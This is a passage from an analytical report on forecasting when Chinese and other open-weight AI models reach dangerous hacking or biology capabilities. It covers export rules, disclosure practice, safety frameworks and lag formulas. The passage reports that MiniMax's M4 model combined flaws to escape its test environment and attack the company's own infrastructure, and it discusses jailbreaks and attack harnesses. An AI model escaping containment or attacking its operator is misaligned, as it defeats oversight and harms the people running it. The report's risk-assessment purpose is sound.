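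On 17 July, President Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against reading too much into this, because Xi's next point in the same speech was about risk and control. In Webster's view, the government wanted both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed the first formal rules, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. In an interview published as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce explained that the new bans would include AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the new restrictions would include AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. The ministry was worried that non-state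 groups could obtain such technology and attack critical infrastructure.

However, the draft is lenient towards open releases. A company that wants to publish AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, which the ministry described as little more than reporting the export. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the rules would not apply to R1 or other models whose weights are already online.

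Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. The form asks for the recipient and the destination country, which are questions that don't suit open weights, since anyone can download them. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the account also said that the restrictions would not cover foreign customers who use Chinese models through a website, an app or an API. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies can carry on selling "as usual". Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the registration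 rule began.

Chinese authorities have given themselves a way to stop open releases but have not yet used it against a leading model. It is unclear whether a developer could rely on the exception for open source if officials decided that its general-purpose model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology. An automatic licence makes sense for a restricted technology, but a banned technology cannot be exported at all. The public consultation ended on 15 November.

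The notice probably didn't prompt Moonshot to remove the data, because Moonshot launched the model only a week later and must have changed the training data well before the launch. The talks in June and July could have influenced the removal.

### What Washington might restrict

In July 2026, one of the main questions in Washington was whether to restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

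A restriction of this kind could stop American companies from building products on Kimi or Qwen and American cloud providers from hosting them. It would do little against criminals, who can download the weights elsewhere, and would not affect copies in other countries. It might still make Chinese companies slightly less keen to publish their weights, since American businesses are among the users they hope to win.

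Restrictions on American closed models can give foreign companies a reason to prefer open-weight ones. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls, but foreign companies had lost access overnight, which would not have happened with a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

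### The open frontier without China

On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for K3.1 Pro. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on public tests and on private tasks from its own businesses. Muse Spark Open, in the last column, is Meta's model.

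| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 56.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 61.2 | 1.0 |
| Amazon's private tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 28.1 |

Of these three tests, Ergo beats K3.1 Pro only on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of training, but it chose the tasks and designed the model for this kind of work. Amazon also ranks Ergo first among open-weight models on FrontierSWE v2, another coding test. Ergo and K3.1 Pro both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but on the private tasks Ergo trails it by about 20 points and K3.1 Pro by about 27. This is further evidence that public tests make open-weight models look stronger than they are. Meta's model is far behind, so forecasters who expected Meta to release the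 strongest open weights were wrong about Meta as well as China.

On 3 December, Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index than K3.1 Pro, so the open frontier would have been 84 days further back without Chinese models. The difference is smaller at a fixed score. Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score of 323 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to pass it, on 4 November, and Ergo reached it only 27 days later. The delay without Chinese models is still unknown at K3.1 Pro's score of 337, because no American open-weight model has reached that score.

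Chinese companies mattered much more a year earlier. In December 2025, more than twenty models from five Chinese companies ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then the top American open-weight model, on a leaderboard based on user votes. Ergo is also only one release, and Amazon could keep its successor closed.

The comparison also assumes that American companies would have behaved the same way without Chinese competitors. They might have had less reason to publish, and they would not have had the methods that Chinese companies describe in their papers. But Amazon says its customers want open weights to run and adapt models themselves. This demand would have been greater without Chinese models to meet it. If all Chinese developers stopped publishing now, a forecaster might expect the next open-weight crossing one to three months later than otherwise, and should allow for a much longer delay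 in case Amazon stopped too.

### How likely the next strong Chinese model is to be open

A forecaster could put the probability at about 80% that the next Chinese model to come within six months of the closed frontier will have public weights within a month of its launch. This assumes an 80% chance that the model comes from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which usually publish their flagships, and a 20% chance that it comes from a company with a more mixed record, such as Alibaba or ByteDance. With a 90% chance of publication for the first group and 40% for the second, the total is

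0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8

These inputs are judgements, and the second group's 40% is little more than a guess.

A dangerous capability spreads if even one company releases the weights of a model that has it, so the chance that at least one does matters more than what any particular company decides. Even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each had an independent 20% chance of keeping their next flagship closed, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. A government ban would stop all three at once. If the probability of a ban within the next six months is 5%, the chance that none of them releases a flagship's weights is about 6%, nearly all of it due to the ban. A forecaster should therefore watch the Ministry of Commerce more closely than any one company's plans.

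The clearest reason to lower the 80% would be a final export list without the automatic licence for open source. A serious attack on Chinese systems by someone using a Chinese open-weight model would be another. Chinese companies could also stop releasing their strongest models as open weights without an order from Beijing, for example if one took the lead or obtained enough chips to serve its customers itself.

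A delay in publishing weights might be the first visible sign that a Chinese company is withholding its strongest model. Since June 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of their flagships within about two weeks of launch. If either left a new flagship's weights unpublished for a month without explanation, a forecaster should cut the probability of their release to perhaps 50% and check whether other Chinese companies were delaying theirs too.

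## The assumption that developers will report dangerous capabilities themselves

Forecasters usually learn from a model's developer that the model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Forecasters can rely on such announcements only if developers test for these capabilities and publish what they find.

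How much a developer's silence means depends on how often developers report. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and its developer then publishes nothing. If developers report a share *r* of all crossings,

P(crossed | no report) = 0.5 × (1 − r) / (0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.5)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% probability that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, and its developer reports nothing. If developers report 90% of crossings, the probability falls to 9%. If they report only 20%, it falls to 44%, so the lack of a report is very weak evidence that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

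### What Chinese developers publish

A developer can disclose its technical methods, the results of its dangerous-capability tests, and a safety framework. Only the test results bear directly on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they need some detail to be useful. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI described how it set up its biology tests and gave human and expert scores for comparison.

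Chinese developers have often published their methods in more detail than American ones, but little about dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | Technical methods | Dangerous-capability results | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | detailed papers on V3 and R1 | refusal and jailbreak tests for R1 (2025) | summary published in December 2026 |
| Alibaba | open Qwen models; a report on its safety measures (2025) | some results on misaligned behaviour | none by June 2026 |
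| Moonshot | code and training infrastructure for K3 | hacking scores for K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | a stated aim for cyber capability |
| Z.ai | open GLM models and documentation | hacking scores for GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | none by June 2026 |

DeepSeek's Nature paper, published eight months after R1's weights, includes a safety report. In it, DeepSeek describes the filter on its own service and gives results from six public safety benchmarks and a set of in-house tests. It also tested R1's safety in several languages and its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek judged R1 moderately safe on its own, about as safe as GPT-4o, and safer with the filter.

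These tests measure whether R1 produces harmful content when asked, not whether it could break into a network or guide someone through a laboratory procedure. A model too weak to cause serious harm can still do badly on them, and a model that does well can become dangerous once somebody removes its refusals. DeepSeek did at least report R1's results without the filter, which are the results that matter to anyone who downloads the weights.

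DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If this is right, the company knew more about these dangers than it disclosed.

In 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, noted that Alibaba had published a report on its alignment measures, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content screening. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, credits the company with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions. This information is useful for judging how a model behaves, but reveals little about what a criminal could do with it.

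Moonshot AI's disclosures improved during 2026. None of the 35 tests it published with Kimi K3 in July covered cyberattack or biology. For K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot again led with coding, science and office work, but it also released hacking scores and explained that it had removed security data from the training. It aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). There is no test or score in that statement at which Moonshot would hold a model back, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Moonshot has kept to it.

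### DeepSeek's new policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy on systemic risk. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each unreleased model with existing ones in each area and put it in one of three tiers:

- L1: weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
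- L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the best closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse the remaining risks, take measures against them and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3: at least as strong as the best closed models. The committee can approve a release only if the remaining risk is below DeepSeek's red line by a sufficient margin.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, release another version instead, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

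The policy addresses an obvious weakness of R1's safety report. 刘 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will run tests in all four areas on every model it plans to open, with the safeguards of its own service removed. But DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive and one that is inclined to. That distinction matters less for open weights, since anyone with the skill and money to retrain a model can change its inclinations.

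The committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and teams, and it may invite outside experts. The company must keep written records of its reasons for releasing an L3 model, but these are internal. Outsiders might therefore see only that DeepSeek published the weights, not the model's tier or scores. 刘 also doubts that AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

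### Which rules reach a Chinese developer

Several sets of rules and promises ask developers to test their models or disclose risks.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it cover a Chinese company that publishes weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | a public framework with risk thresholds, and no release if the developer cannot keep risks below them | only if it signed, as Z.ai did; not legally binding |
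| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | tests for severe threats, a safety team, openness about models' abilities and limits | only if it signed, as Alibaba and DeepSeek did; not legally binding |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | attention to a list of risks and recommended countermeasures | yes, as guidance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | assessment and reduction of systemic risks, with reports to the EU's AI Office | yes, if the model is on the EU market and poses systemic risk; signing the code is voluntary |
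| California's SB 53 | a published framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | in principle, above 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also require annual revenue over $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | a published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | in principle, for frontier models used in the state; the main duties also require revenue over $500 million |

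Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, was among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments, which called on signatories to publish a framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It still had not published one in June 2026, and the commitments set no penalty for this. By contrast, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

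A state-backed industry alliance organised the December 2024 commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed. Five others signed an updated version. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described growing concern in China about risk as Chinese models improved. But companies could meet the commitments without naming a level of capability that would stop a release, so forecasters could infer little from a signature about what a company would do with a dangerous model.

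### Chinese law

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. The assessments they require deal mainly with content, such as political speech and discrimination. A company that only uploads weights for download isn't offering such a service, although DeepSeek and its competitors also run chatbots that are covered.

The broader AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a standards committee that works with China's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the regulator as using these updates to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI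 and biology. These are the right subjects for a forecaster, but a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring the guidance.

Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed AI laws. The third, from Nanjing University, wrote only a short statement of principles that more specific rules could build on, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI ethics and risk monitoring, but AI Safety in China found that it creates no new binding duties for developers.

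China's courts may have more effect in the meantime. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so someone who suffers harm must also show that the provider was at fault. Developers of more autonomous systems have a greater duty of care. This could encourage companies to test their models, but those worried about being sued might not want to publish bad results.

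### European and American law

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that place a model on the European market, and offering weights for download can count as doing so. Its exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. V3 was trained with less than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the law presumes such a risk, but a larger Chinese model could exceed that threshold.

A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code of practice or in another way. Under the code, it writes a safety framework and sends reports on its models to the AI Office. The public may see only summaries, so a European official could know that a model had crossed a threshold without forecasters knowing.

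DeepSeek may have written its new policy with this law in mind. The code singles out four systemic risks, and DeepSeek's four areas are nearly the same, except that the code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also uses the term "systemic risk" and published a summary instead of the full document, as the code allows. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that European rules can affect what a Chinese developer discloses.

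SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights can count. But DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute needed for the law to cover it. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, though outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold. California and New York would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

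American developers, by contrast, have a strong reason to write one framework that satisfies both SB 53 and the European code. METR (2025) drafted a reference framework that marks which parts come from each.

### Independent audits

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Moonshot was not one of the nine companies.

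| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests. But the American company xAI and the French company Mistral did worse overall than Z.ai and Alibaba. A forecaster who trusts every Western developer to report dangerous capabilities is therefore making nearly the same mistake as one who ignores Chinese developers.

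The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An F can mean that a company ran no tests or did not disclose them, and it does not mean that the company's models are especially dangerous.

Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in 2025 that tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents this as a response to developers' own assessments, which lack common standards and independent checks. The platform matters most for biology and chemistry, where other published tests of Chinese models are scarce.

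In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, after an update to the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold is part of Concordia's own index, so a model that crosses it has not necessarily crossed one in OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

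Chinese developers can also request an assessment in China. The newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations. Companies choose whether to take part, so readers can infer little about a model from a missing result.

### Whether Chinese practice is improving

Much of the improvement by Chinese developers came after the July grades, so judging them only by those grades would be unfair. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 in August and delayed releasing the model's weights. Moonshot released hacking scores in October, and DeepSeek published its policy in December.

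MiniMax went further that month with its M4 model. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax reported that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. The model also combined flaws to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

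Forecasters need this sort of result, and a Chinese company volunteered it. It also means that there is a stronger version of M4 than the one outsiders can download. Testers who examine only the public weights could date the first crossing by a Chinese model too late.

The trend before August was worse, with DeepSeek falling from D to F and Z.ai from D to D- between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai said it was developing a plan for existential risk, but the summer 2026 edition still criticised it for deferring to government guidance. The recent disclosures are also mostly about hacking. None of the Chinese companies' disclosures described here includes a detailed result on whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

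### What American reports leave out

American frameworks are voluntary too, except where laws such as SB 53 impose duties, and they differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they also differ in how often companies test and how large a buffer they leave before a threshold. Two companies could therefore report the same ability at different times, or only one of them could report it.

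OpenAI promised in its framework to publish test results for "major deployments", but reserved the right to redact them to protect intellectual property or safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 75% for reporting which risks it faces, but 53% for transparency overall. A model that OpenAI uses only internally might not count as a major deployment, even if it is the first to cross a threshold.

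American disclosures can also come late. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before its launch on 7 April 2026. The weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, became public 143 days after that launch. Outsiders therefore missed the first 42 of the 185 days between staff access and the open-weight release, or nearly a quarter of the possible warning time. Staff may have had a weaker version at first, in which case outsiders missed less.

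These gaps make US reports less reliable for dating when a model first crossed a dangerous capability threshold, but US reports are still more informative than Chinese ones. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish results on hacking and biology that outsiders can compare across models. DeepSeek's main safety report on R1 contained no comparable measurement of either.

### How quickly outside testers fill the gap

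When a developer discloses little, forecasters have to wait for someone else to test the model. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025, more than eight months after R1. CAISI has since become much faster. The table below gives the number of days from a model's launch to a published evaluation by CAISI, alone or with AISI.

| Model | Hacking | Mathematics, science and software | Biological misuse |
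|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | 36 | not covered |
| DeepSeek V4 | 7 | 7 | not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 to 48 | 18 to 48 | refusals only |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | not covered | not covered |

The figure for GLM-5.2 is a range because the model launched on 13 June 2026 and CAISI's assessment followed in July. AISI also published its more detailed study of hacking by V4 and GLM-5.2 in July, about three months after V4's launch. So a quick first test can be followed by a long wait for tests of attacks on simulated networks, which are the most informative about serious harm.

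K3 was the only one of these models that the institutes assessed before its weights became public, and they did so only four days before. Moonshot could in theory have used those days to reconsider releasing them, but UK AISI and CAISI had only preliminary results by then. CAISI could test V4 more fully, running it on cloud-based chips, but it published its results a week after the model became available to download.

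Independent assessments may not come quickly. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 appeared 46 days after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and about five weeks after it released the weights. An attacker could have used the model throughout that time, while defenders who waited for an independent assessment knew only what Moonshot had told them.

The government assessments of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 give no date on which outsiders learned what the models could do in biology. Concordia AI's platform partly fills this gap with its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May. If the report covered models released up to the end of March, outsiders waited between 59 days for results on the newest and 148 days for results on any released on 1 January. A forecaster might therefore allow one to seven weeks for a first outside test of hacking, and two to five months for biology.

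### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

A dangerous open-weight release could also change how American companies protect their own models. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

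Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

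Companies revise these documents often. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when approaching a red line, and that some had made them conditional on what competitors do. It singled out version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a retreat. 刘 reports that OpenAI described further risk-management measures on 18 November 2026. The 2025 clauses show how such an exception works, but a forecaster should check which version is in force when a rival's model comes out.

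A reasonable argument supports the exception. If anyone can download a model that helps with an attack, an American company prevents little harm by refusing the same help to its customers, and its safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. But a closed model may be easier to use or more reliable, so removing its safeguards could still help attackers. Standards could also fall across the industry if each company needs to be only slightly stricter than the least careful one. Reviewers for the index complained of a "moving goalpost".

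Open-weight models could easily meet the safeguards part of OpenAI's condition, because few safeguards survive the release of the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits even in the hosted version that UK AISI and CAISI tested. It is harder to show that a model is high-risk, especially in biology, where an American company might have to run the tests itself.

Chinese developers also adjust to their rivals. Moonshot aims not to extend the absolute frontier in hacking, which moves whenever a stronger model appears. DeepSeek's tiers also depend on what others have released. In June 2026, a model with slightly weaker hacking skills than Claude Mythos 5 would have been ahead of every open-weight model, which would have put it in L2 for cyberattack. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The same model could now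 fall into L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without asking its ethics committee about the cyberattack risk.

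## How to include Chinese developers in a forecast

To turn a US-centred forecast into one for open-weight models, a forecaster has to estimate how long the first open-weight developer will take to reach the threshold after a US company does, how likely it is to publish the weights, and how likely an open-weight model is to reach the threshold first. The forecaster doesn't need to include nationality in the calculation, even though most of the companies concerned are Chinese.

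The idea of a lag is older than R1. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how a developer with a large budget reaches a capability first, and one with a moderate budget reaches it later, once training has become more efficient. By then the larger developer has used the same gains to move further ahead. In this model, compute and efficiency alone determine the lag. But DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, although its compute suggested it would take eleven, so measured lags are a safer basis for forecasts than lags derived from chip counts.

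### The formula

Divide the forecast period into quarters. The chance that a follower will be able to cross the threshold by the end of quarter T is

F = Σ c(q) × P(lag ≤ T − q)

where c(q) is the chance that the first closed model crosses in quarter q, and the sum runs over all quarters up to T. The chance that an open-weight model crosses by then is

P = 1 − (1 − r × F) × (1 − s)

Here r is the chance that a developer publishes the weights in time, and s is the chance that an open-weight model crosses by a separate route. The formula is one minus the chance that both routes fail, calculated as if the routes were independent.

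The figures in this example are illustrative. A closed model has a 20% chance of first crossing the threshold in each quarter of the year. The lag has a 25% chance of being one quarter, a 50% chance of being two and a 25% chance of being three.

| Closed crossing | Chance | Longest lag that still fits into the year | Chance of such a lag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20% | 3 quarters | 100% | 20% |
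| Second quarter | 20% | 2 quarters | 75% | 15% |
| Third quarter | 20% | 1 quarter | 25% | 5% |
| Fourth quarter | 20% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 80% | | | 40% |

So there is an 80% chance of a closed crossing by the end of the year, but only a 40% chance that an open-weight developer can follow by then. A 90% chance of release reduces this to 36%. Adding a 5% chance of the separate route gives

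1 − (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.39

Closed models have already crossed many thresholds. For these, the forecaster needs only the lag until an open-weight model crosses, but should exclude lags that have already passed. If a closed model crossed a quarter ago and no open-weight model has followed, a lag of one quarter is no longer possible, and the chances of two and three quarters rise to 67% and 33%.

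### What moves the answer

Halving or doubling the lag changes the result more than any other plausible correction.

| Change to the example | Follower able to cross by year's end | Open-weight crossing by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 39% |
| Lag halved | 60% | 56% |
| Lag doubled | 10% | 14% |
| Chance of release 50% instead of 90% | 40% | 24% |
| Separate route 20% instead of 5% | 40% | 49% |

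Halving the lags makes some of them include half-quarters, so that row assumes closed crossings are spread evenly within each quarter. A forecaster who believed the lag was at least a year would put the follower's chance at zero and the final answer at 5%.

Published lags come only from models that developers released, so the 90% chance of release has to account for models that developers keep to themselves. It should also refer to models at the threshold rather than to models in general. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that governments may settle on tiered openness, encouraging open weights up to some level of capability and protecting the most advanced models as national security assets. DeepSeek's new policy and MiniMax's decision to keep part of M4's abilities out of the public version are both signs of a move in that direction.

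One company's refusal may only delay the crossing. Suppose that the first follower has an 80% chance of publishing, and that a second follower, also with an 80% chance, is one quarter behind. In the example, the second has a 20% chance of being able to cross by the end of the year, so the total is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.20 ≈ 0.35

That is almost the same as the 36% from a single 90% chance.

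### Dating the closed crossing

The formula's result can be only as accurate as its first input. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models that took different tests on one scale of ability and finds that the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the frontier would reach a threshold one unit above today's best model in about 22 months (1 / 0.55 years), with a range of 18 to 27 months.

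That range is too narrow because it covers only uncertainty about the past slope. The paper calls its own extrapolation naive and warns that it ignores what drives the trend. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, so the slope already reflects one change of method, and another could make it steeper or flatter. A forecaster also has to judge where a dangerous capability lies on a general scale, and hacking tests show that this judgement can be badly wrong for a single model.

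### A lower bar for open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also proposes correcting for the further training that users can do on open weights. It treats an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower capability at release than a closed one.

In a forecast, further training shortens the lag. Suppose it could add 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier there has risen by about 14 points a year, so the gain equals three months of progress. Subtracting three months from every lag in the example raises the final answer from 39% to 56%, the same result as halving the lag.

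Forecasters can easily overcorrect for Chinese open-weight models, since some ways of improving a model work for closed ones as well. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports on a hacking index from the consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested nine American and nine Chinese models under the same conditions. Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet, also a closed model, scored 13. With an attack harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos. A harness therefore helps both closed and open models reach a given level of hacking ability sooner, but it need not change the time between them.

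Wallace and colleagues made the comparison more even by including a version of OpenAI's closed o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks. A forecaster who estimates the lag from tests like this should adjust it for further training in the dangerous skill, but not for the removal of refusals.

### When a crossing becomes known

A crossing takes place when the model exists or its weights become public. Outsiders may learn of it much later:

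date known = date of crossing + time until someone publishes a convincing test

For open-weight models, that time has recently been one to seven weeks for hacking and perhaps two to five months for biology. In the example, a delay of one quarter means outsiders know of a crossing by the end of the year only if it happened by the end of September. The chance that a follower can cross by then is 20%, or 18% after allowing for release. Including three quarters of the 5% chance from the separate route, the total is 21%.

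So there is a 39% chance that an open-weight model has crossed by the end of the year, but only a 21% chance that anyone outside can say so. If the year ends without a published crossing, the chance that one has happened anyway is

(0.39 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.23

Someone planning defences should use this 23% and not treat the threshold as uncrossed.

The lag also depends on its starting date. GLM-5.3's weights came out 185 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, but 80 days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable overall as Mythos Preview. Both lags are reasonable, but each has to be added to the kind of date it was measured from. Adding 80 days to the date when a company's staff first use a model with a given capability would put the open-weight date more than three months too early.

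*How good is Mythos?* points out the same mismatch in estimates of progress. Charts often date Mythos Preview by its announcement and every other model by its general release, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it was.

### When a developer publishes no tests

When a developer publishes nothing about a dangerous capability, it is a mistake to record "no dangerous capability found."

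A forecaster should start with independent scores for the capability in question, even if they are a few weeks old. If there are none, the forecaster can use results from models of similar general ability that have been tested on it. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, close to GPT-5 (150.0), Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Without any biology results for K2.6, a forecaster could start from the biology results of those three.

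The interval around K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2, so the estimate should be wide. It should also account for what the developer is known for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security flaws, and matching models on general ability would not have reflected that.

If a developer rarely reports crossings, its silence changes the estimate only slightly. For example, if comparable models suggest a 30% chance of a crossing, silence from a developer that reports one crossing in five lowers it to 26%. The same applies to an American company that doesn't report. If a company is normally silent, its silence is also no sign that it is hiding something.

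### Lags that vary by subject

A single lag may not fit every capability. Hacking and general ability have had similar lags on average in 2026, but biology could be quite different, and even two biology tests can show different gaps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's closed frontier model on practical know-how and troubleshooting. The gap between open and closed models was far wider on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 45.1% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini, 38.4% for human experts and 21.6% for Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B. The other open-weight models in the comparison scored below 20%.

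Both results date from mid-2025, and QwQ-32B is a small model, so its size may explain part of the second gap. Still, a forecaster would have set the lag in biology near zero after seeing only the first test, but might have chosen a year after seeing only the second. A forecast can account for this by using a separate lag for each threshold, taken from the test closest to the harm, with a wider range where there are only one or two tests. For biology today, that probably means giving some weight to every row of the lag table above, from halved to doubled.

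### Lags that jump

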